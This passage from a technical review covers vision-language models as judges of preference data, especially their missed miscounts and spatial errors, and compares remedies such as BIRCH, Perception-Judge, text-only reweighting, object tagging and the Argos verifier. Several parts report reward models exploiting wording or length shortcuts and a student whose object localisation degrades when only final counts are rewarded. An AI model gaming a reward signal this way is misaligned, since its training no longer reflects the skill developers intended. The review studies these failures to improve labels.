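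Some evidence connects the reliability of the labels with the outcome of training. Han and colleagues checked a sample of 100 short answers from LLaVA-1.5 by hand. The model's denials of claims were correct 94% of the time for the existence of objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. After training on such answers, the student gained 20.2 points on absent objects and 4.5 on attributes, but lost 9.4 on relations. This order is consistent with less reliable labels producing smaller gains. However, three categories are too few to establish a pattern, and the captions in the training data had been ranked only by claims about objects.

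Han and colleagues left claims about attributes and relations out of the caption ranking after trying to include them. With those claims included, the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 12.5% to 15.2%, and the F1 score on AMBER's questions barely changed. They suggest this was partly because the model answers questions about attributes and relations less accurately. The images and the judge stayed the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of noisier labels, but the rise was in hallucinated objects, not errors about position.

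An earlier approach instead used separate reward models for objects, attributes and relations. A student trained this way loses reward for a wrong relation even when every object is right. However, counts had no separate reward model, and a vision-language model supplied the labels. Splitting the reward makes it clearer what the student did wrong, but a judge that cannot check a relation will still label it badly.

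### Counts that stayed the same

Training on a model's own answers should help least with counting, because a model that can't count the objects in an image has no better answer to compare with. Han and colleagues list exact counting among their student model's remaining failures. In their example, both the original model and the student answered "several" when asked how many oysters were in a photograph of five. This vague answer avoids a wrong number, but preference training didn't cause it, since the original model gave the same answer. Han and colleagues suggest adding an explicit counting mechanism or outside supervision.

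Overall scores can hide such a failure. The same student's score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that includes counting and spatial relations, rose from 2.36 to 2.71 out of 6. The comparison by Han and colleagues also gives only overall scores for Silkie, a student trained on GPT-4V's preferences in the VLFeedback dataset. Silkie answered 82.2% of AMBER's questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for Qwen-VL, the model it started from. Such a small change could mean that nothing changed within the categories, or that better answers about objects offset worse ones about numbers.

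Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, report scores on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial reasoning together. They built their own preference pairs by having GPT-4o change a detail in a correct answer, such as "four planes" to "six planes", while keeping the style and length almost the same. The edited answer was always the rejected one, so no judge had to find the error. In a check of 500 pairs, 97% met the requirements.

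| Model | Source of the preference labels | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 62.1 |
| RLAIF-V | Verdicts of another open model | 59.8 |
| SIMA | The model's verdicts on its own answers | 60.1 |
| CSR | The model's own scores, with a correction | 61.1 |
| HA-DPO | Inserted errors | 62.0 |
| POVID | Inserted errors | 62.3 |
| VaPR | Inserted errors, same style and length | 62.9 |

All three student models trained on a model's verdicts scored lower after training, while those trained on inserted errors scored about the same or slightly higher. This would be expected if judges miss wrong counts and positions. But the students were also trained on different images and answers, and the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B does not show the pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 62.6 after SIMA and 62.4 after CSR.

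A small drop on CV-Bench can also be unrelated to wrong labels. Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on only the correct answers from their pairs, and its score fell to 59.5, slightly below RLAIF-V's. Small gains need the same caution, because Qi and Wang found that counting scores on CV-Bench improved for every student they trained, including one that received none of their new question pairs.

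SIMA shows a different weakness of AI feedback. The two answers in each pair were often nearly identical, and 20% of the pairs were exact duplicates. During training, the model favoured the preferred answer only about half the time, no better than chance. The model trained with POVID soon favoured the preferred answer in every training pair, but Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise rejected answers by their greater length and different wording, which doesn't require counting objects.

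A better judge would make labels more accurate, but even nearly perfect labels about counts and positions produced only modest gains. Training on VaPR's pairs raised CV-Bench scores by 0.6 to 2.5 points across six models from the LLaVA and Qwen families. The strongest of the six, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 80.1 to 81.1. The 30,000 pairs cover ten kinds of task, so only some concern counting or position, and a larger share might have helped more.

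## Trials of ways to make judges catch these errors

When a fix works, it helps show what caused the errors. If a judge catches more miscounts when given a sharper image or a tool that locates the objects, that points to perception failure. If it catches more with the same image but a different way of reaching its verdict, it could already detect the objects well enough, which points to response anchoring. Retraining a judge gives weaker evidence because it can change both how the judge reads an image and how it decides.

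### Correcting both answers before comparing them

BIRCH, the remedy for informativeness bias proposed in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, changes only the way the judge decides. It requires no training and has three steps:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image. It fixes whatever contradicts the image and removes unsupported claims, with a short explanation. In the paper's example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a remark that the exact model can't be confirmed.
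2. The judge merges the two corrected answers into one text.
3. The judge compares the original answers with the corrected text and picks the better one.

For the two harbour descriptions, the corrected text should read something like "Seven boats rest at their moorings in soft morning light, while a small buoy bobs to the left of the pier." The wrong description then contradicts this text on the number of boats and the position of the buoy, and matches it only on the morning light.

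Zou and colleagues compared BIRCH with two simpler methods that also make the judge write something about the image first. In one, the judge writes a caption. The other is the earlier test in which the judge used its own answer as a reference. Accuracy on the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge was:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Own caption | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
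| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

Llama gained the most, at 9.8 points. Gains on VL-RewardBench were smaller, between 2.6 and 5.8 points. Five of the eight judges tested on MLLM-as-a-Judge now beat always picking the more informative answer, which is right about 68% of the time.

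The two simpler methods serve as controls. They gave the judge an extra look at the same image but hardly helped, so the extra look can't explain BIRCH's gain. BIRCH also makes the judge go through the claims in both answers. When the more informative answer was wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, and Llama's from 29.3% to 50.7%. The image and the model were the same, so on many of these pairs the judge could have found the error but had not checked for it, which is response anchoring in the broad sense.

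GPT-4o still got more than half of these pairs wrong. Some of the remaining errors are presumably perception failures, which a new procedure can't fix.

BIRCH also avoids a side effect of using the judge's own answer as a reference. That method made GPT-4o less accurate on pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 80.7% because it rejected true details that its reference didn't mention. In one case it marked an answer down for giving the correct position of a "No Stop" sign. Similarly, if the reference left out the buoy, a judge could mark down a description that correctly placed the buoy to the left of the pier. With BIRCH, accuracy on these pairs rose to 90.1%, since the corrected text keeps the true details from both answers.

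The extra step roughly doubles judging time. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 graphics processor, the average rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds per pair, which adds 100 hours for 100,000 pairs. Zou and colleagues report no separate results for counts or positions, and they did not train a student on BIRCH's verdicts.

### When the correction contains the wrong count

BIRCH uses the same model to write the correction and judge the descriptions, so it depends on what that model can see. If the judge correctly counts seven boats, the correction exposes the miscount. If it counts six, the corrected text contradicts both descriptions, and the judge may choose between them based on the soft morning light instead. If it counts eight, the corrected text supports the wrong description and gives the judge a written reason to reject the right one.

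The last case could produce worse training labels than an ordinary judge. An ordinary judge that misses a miscount may pick either description, but a judge whose corrected text repeats the miscount will almost always pick the wrong one. Such a judge has to catch at least half of the miscounts for most of its labels to be right, by the earlier calculation.

Zou and colleagues describe a similar failure. The correct figure was 5,200 million, which one answer gave, but the other gave 5.2 million. BIRCH left the wrong figure in the corrected text. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unable to read or work out the figure, or that the more informative answer may have influenced it while it was writing the correction. The second explanation would be response anchoring at an earlier step. The judge starts from the candidates' wording, so it has read "eight boats" before it counts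 any. Asking for the count in a separate request, without the descriptions, and then adding it to the correction might help, but they did not test this.

In another failure, the corrected text was reliable and the judge still chose the wrong answer. The question was what a balloon was filled with, and the judge preferred a more detailed answer that never named the contents over the correct answer, a light gas. A judge may therefore not use the right facts even when it is given them in writing, as the FOCUS tests with reference answers also showed.

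The quality of the corrections varied with the model that made them. When GPT-5 scored correctness, the original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21, while corrections by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. BIRCH also raised Gemini's accuracy more, by 6.5 points compared with 3.3 for LLaVA. This would be expected if the method can only remove errors that the judge can detect. However, GPT-5 is also a vision-language judge and may have accepted some wrong counts as correct.

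### Training a judge to rank three answers

Park and colleagues retrained the judge instead. They started from an existing preference dataset and kept preferred answers that matched the known correct answer. A strong vision-language model such as GPT-5 then listed three to six visual details that mattered to the question, such as counts, colours and positions, and used them to write two wrong versions. One has a wrong visual detail but sound reasoning. The other has a wrong visual detail and faulty reasoning. For the harbour, the three answers might be:

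- "Four boats lie to the left of the pier and three to the right, so there are seven."
- "Five boats lie to the left of the pier and three to the right, so there are eight."
- "Five boats lie to the left of the pier and three to the right, so there are nine."

The judge scores all three, and software compares the resulting order with the one above. The reward depends on how close the two orders are:

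| Order given by the judge, best answer first | Reward |
|---|---|
| Seven, eight, nine | 1 |
| Seven, nine, eight | 2/3 |
| Eight, seven, nine | 2/3 |
| Eight, nine, seven | 1/3 |
| Nine, seven, eight | 1/3 |
| Nine, eight, seven | 0 |

Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of five verdicts for each example, and a verdict in the wrong format gets nothing.

The judge loses a third of the reward for ranking "eight" above the correct answer, "seven", and loses the same amount for ranking the two wrong answers in the wrong order. Only the first mistake would reverse the label on a preference pair that contains the correct answer, so a reward designed for training students would probably penalize it more heavily.

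Park and colleagues call the result Perception-Judge. They trained one version from Flex-Judge and tested it on planted visual errors, using their direct question to separate the two failures:

| Judge | Correct verdict | Perception failure | Response anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The total error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%, with response anchoring accounting for 6.5 points of the drop and perception failure for 2.7. Training removed almost half of the anchoring errors but less than a third of the perception failures, which suggests that it mainly changed how the judge uses what it sees. This split is only a rough guide because the paper doesn't give the trained judge's accuracy on the direct questions. If that accuracy also rose, some of the remaining errors would now be classified as anchoring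 instead of perception failure.

One of the paper's examples shows the change in the judges' written reasoning. The image shows two flasks of green particles, and the question is which solution is more concentrated. GPT-4 had answered that flask A held nine particles and flask B seven, and people rated this answer 1 out of 5. The untrained judge began to count flask B, got as far as four in the top row, then adopted the answer's figure of seven and gave a high score. The trained judge counted three, three and four particles in flask B, concluded that B held more than A, and gave a low score.

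### How much the planted errors contributed

The gains were much smaller on human preferences. When Park and colleagues left out ties, Flex-Judge agreed with people on 62.3% of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge before training and 64.5% after. Agreement rose from 66.3% to 69.1% for a second version, trained from Qwen3-VL-4B. The Flex-Judge version became less accurate on four of the benchmark's 14 image collections, including charts.

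A further experiment shows where the gain on human preferences came from. The researchers trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples in three different ways:

| Training | Agreement on pairs, without ties | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 0.404 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 64.1% | 0.454 |
| Pairs with planted errors | 64.4% | 0.458 |
| Planted errors, ranked in threes | 64.8% | 0.476 |

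Training on ordinary preference pairs produced about 70% of the improvement in both columns. The planted errors and the ranking reward added a little more. The experiment tested only against human preferences, so it doesn't show which part of the training reduced errors on planted mistakes.

There are two likely reasons why the judge improved so much more on planted errors than on human preferences. One is that people often prefer an answer for reasons other than a single visual detail, so a judge that catches more of these details will agree with them only slightly more often. The other is that the judge may have learned how planted errors tend to be worded. The correct answers in its training data came from an existing dataset, while a model rewrote all the wrong ones, and the test used similar alterations. Testing Perception-Judge without images would show whether it has such a shortcut,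 as the reward model trained on POVID did.

The training data also omits errors that leave the final answer correct, though these matter in long descriptions. Every wrong version had to lead to a wrong final answer, so an answer to a question about boats would not have qualified if its only error was putting a buoy on the wrong side of the pier. The data includes questions from TallyQA, a counting dataset, and VSR, a dataset on spatial relations, but Park and colleagues report no separate results for counting or spatial errors.

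Perception-Judge still missed some spatial errors. People gave 1 out of 5 to an answer that described a man as holding a plate at a 90-degree angle, but Perception-Judge called it accurate, as both untrained judges had. Park and colleagues attribute such failures to the underlying model's difficulty with three-dimensional structure.

Training used one pass through about 3,000 examples on eight H100 GPUs, and the judge needs no extra step when it grades. A developer could therefore combine it with BIRCH without adding to BIRCH's usual computation. Park and colleagues did not train a student model on the judge's verdicts.

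### Giving less weight to pairs that text can settle

A different training method targets text shortcuts directly. Li, Wen and colleagues, who found the problem in POVID, train two copies of a reward model side by side. One sees the image and both answers, and the other sees only the text. When the text-only copy can predict a label easily, the pair teaches little about images, so it gets less weight in the training of the main model:

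weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss)

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the main model gives the right harbour description a probability of 80%. If the text-only copy gives it 95%, perhaps because the wrong description is full of the kind of detail that planted errors contain, the weight is 0.19. If the text-only copy gives seven and eight boats a probability of 50% each, the weight is 0.76, four times as much. The developer discards the text-only copy after training, so judging takes as much computation as before, but training requires running two models.

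The researchers trained reward models on each of three datasets and tested every model on all three. The new method raised average accuracy on datasets a model had not been trained on from 68.1% to 78.5%. On the dataset it had been trained on, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, as one would expect if the model had given up some shortcuts that worked there. Ordinary models were 39.5 points less accurate on unfamiliar pairs that the text-only copy got wrong than on those it got right. The new method narrowed this gap in every combination of datasets.

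This is good evidence that a preference for certain wording, and not just weak perception, was limiting the reward models, because the images and the model were the same in both conditions and only the weights on the training pairs differed. But the method can't give a model a visual ability it lacks. If the model can't tell seven boats from eight, it can learn only the wording from a pair about boats, however heavily that pair is weighted.

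It might also offer some protection against a biased judge. If a judge nearly always picks the more detailed answer, its labels are easy to predict from text, so they would get little weight. Correct labels would also lose weight when the better answer is the more detailed one. The method would not filter out wrong labels that follow no pattern in the text, because the text-only copy fails to predict those too.

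Li, Wen and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, but did not train a student model with them. With one dataset, the ordinary reward model's choices scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, which was lower than the 43.4 InternVL2-8B scored without selection. The reweighted model's choices scored 44.5. On MMHal-V, a test of hallucination, the reweighted model did better with all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.28 points. GPT-4o scored all these answers, and its strong preference for detail makes the hallucination results less reliable. None of the results separate counts, small objects and positions.

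### Counting by pointing

If the judge misreads the image, it needs a better way to measure what is there. The experiments on small objects showed that cropping can help as long as it doesn't shrink the objects or cut them apart. Another option is to make the judge point to each object in turn as it counts.

*Give the Model a Finger*, published in October 2026, tests a tagging method on nine models. The model gives the coordinates of the objects to mark, and software draws a numbered tag at each place. The software then returns the image with a prompt to check whether any object lacks a tag and whether any two tags share an object. The model can make up to six tool calls before it answers. The tools can't recognise objects, so the model has to find every object on its own. All the tests were counting tasks, and none involved judging another model's answer.

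Pointing did little for accuracy. These are the shares of photographs with an exactly correct count:

| Model | 2–10 objects, direct answer | 2–10 objects, with tags | 8–80 objects, direct answer | 8–80 objects, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 90.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9% | 86.7% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 82.2% | 24.0% | 21.0% |
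| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 65.6% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.6% | 78.9% | 25.0% | 32.0% |

On photographs with few objects, tags helped four of the nine models, but only the gain for Qwen3-VL-32B was statistically clear. On drawings of dots, tags clearly lowered accuracy for four models. Adding tools to crop the image, grey out counted objects and overlay a grid did not change the overall pattern.

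The tags do show how a count goes wrong. In one photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, all of them on apples, missed one and answered 24. The researchers compared every tag with the true positions and counted three kinds of mistake for each 100 objects:

| Model | Objects without a tag | Duplicate tags | Tags on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
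| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 |

A tag that lands just beside a boat counts as two errors in this table, once as a boat without a tag and once as a tag on nothing. Imprecise pointing therefore looks much like failing to see the objects. Claude Sonnet 5's tags missed most objects, but it still counted fairly well on photographs with few objects, so its answers can't have depended entirely on the tags. Its count matched its number of tags only 51.3% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

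The researchers tested whether models based their answers on the tags by secretly removing a correct tag or adding one to an untagged object. The models that pointed precisely tended to change their answers to match the altered tags. Models also rarely revised their tags after seeing them on the image, so asking them to check for missed and duplicate objects had little effect.

Pointing is more promising for detecting a judge's miscounts than for preventing them. If a judge reports a count of eight boats in the harbour but has placed seven tags, or has placed two tags almost on top of each other, software could flag the verdict without knowing the true count, and the developer could discard the pair. The developer could also have the judge count again in the opposite direction. If the answer depends on where the judge starts, it shouldn't decide a training label. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer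 51.5 percentage points more often when told to reverse direction than when it repeated the same count. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 0.7 points.

These checks would miss the apple error, in which every tag was correct and the answer matched the number of tags. They would also take several requests per image instead of one.

### Checking points with a detector

Separate software can also check the coordinates a model gives for objects. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Argos, a system that scores a student model's answers during reinforcement learning. The student has to give coordinates for the objects it mentions in its reasoning. A vision-language model then picks suitable tests for each answer from a list, such as an exact match for a multiple-choice question or a comparison of meaning for a sentence.

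Argos checks the coordinates in a photograph with two specialised models. A detector draws a box around the object that the student named, and a segmentation model traces the object's outline inside the box. A point scores 1 if it falls within the outline and 0 otherwise, and the grounding score is the average over all points. The detector does poorly on charts and diagrams, so Argos replaces it there with a model trained to point. A larger model also rates how well the reasoning supports the answer.

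A wrong final answer earns nothing, however good the points are. For a correct one, the reward is:

reward = (1 + grounding + 0.1 × reasoning) / 2.1

If a student correctly answers "seven", places six of its seven points on boats and gets 0.9 for reasoning, its reward is 0.93. The condition on the final answer prevents a faulty detector from making a wrong count score well.

The grounding score doesn't check the count. A student could mark the same boat seven times, leave out the buoy, and still get full marks for grounding. If the detector missed the buoy, a student that correctly pointed to it could lose points. Argos checks the count only by comparing the final answer with a known correct one. One of the available tests accepts numbers within 5% of the correct value, so if Argos chose that test for a counting question, it would accept an answer of 21 boats when there are 20.

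Unlike the other trials here, this one trained a student and measured it. Tan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first trained it on about 85,000 worked examples that refer to objects by their coordinates, and then applied reinforcement learning with Argos. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CounterCurate (left/right and above/below) | 61.4% | 85.3% |
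| CV-Bench (counting and spatial reasoning) | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| HallusionBench (hallucination and illusions) | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| SugarCrepe (replaced or added objects and details) | 85.2% | 86.4% |

The 24-point gain on left/right and above/below is by far the largest improvement on spatial relations in any of these trials. A smaller experiment suggests that the visual checks had little to do with it. The researchers took the student after its first stage of training and gave three copies different rewards, using about 1,500 examples:

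| Reward | CounterCurate | CV-Bench | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 82.5% | 77.5% | 86.7% |
| Final answer and grounding | 81.9% | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Final answer, grounding and reasoning | 81.9% | 79.5% | 88.0% |

The copy rewarded only for correct final answers did best on left/right and above/below. The gain must therefore have come mostly from the worked examples or from rewarding correct answers, and neither needs a detector during reinforcement learning. Argos may still have helped earlier, because it also selected the worked examples, and only about 3% of the reasoning that other models wrote was usable. No student was trained on unselected examples, so the contribution of that selection is unknown.

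On CV-Bench, the grounding check alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and the full set of checks raised it by 2.0 points. The checks also helped a little on SugarCrepe, where a wrong caption may contain an invented object. Differences this small could easily come from chance in a single training run.

A further experiment gives a better reason to check the points. Tan and colleagues trained students on questions from PixMo-Count, a collection of photographs with known counts. When a student was rewarded only for the final number, its points rapidly became less accurate, and its accuracy on other kinds of question also fell. Argos reduced this damage. Apparently, a student rewarded only for the right number can get worse at locating the objects it counts, and checking the number alone would not reveal this.

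The checks require running several models on every answer during training. More seriously, Argos needs a known correct answer for each question. A developer has one for "How many boats are there?" if someone has counted them, but not for "What does the photograph show?", where the judge has to choose which boats, buoys and positions to check.
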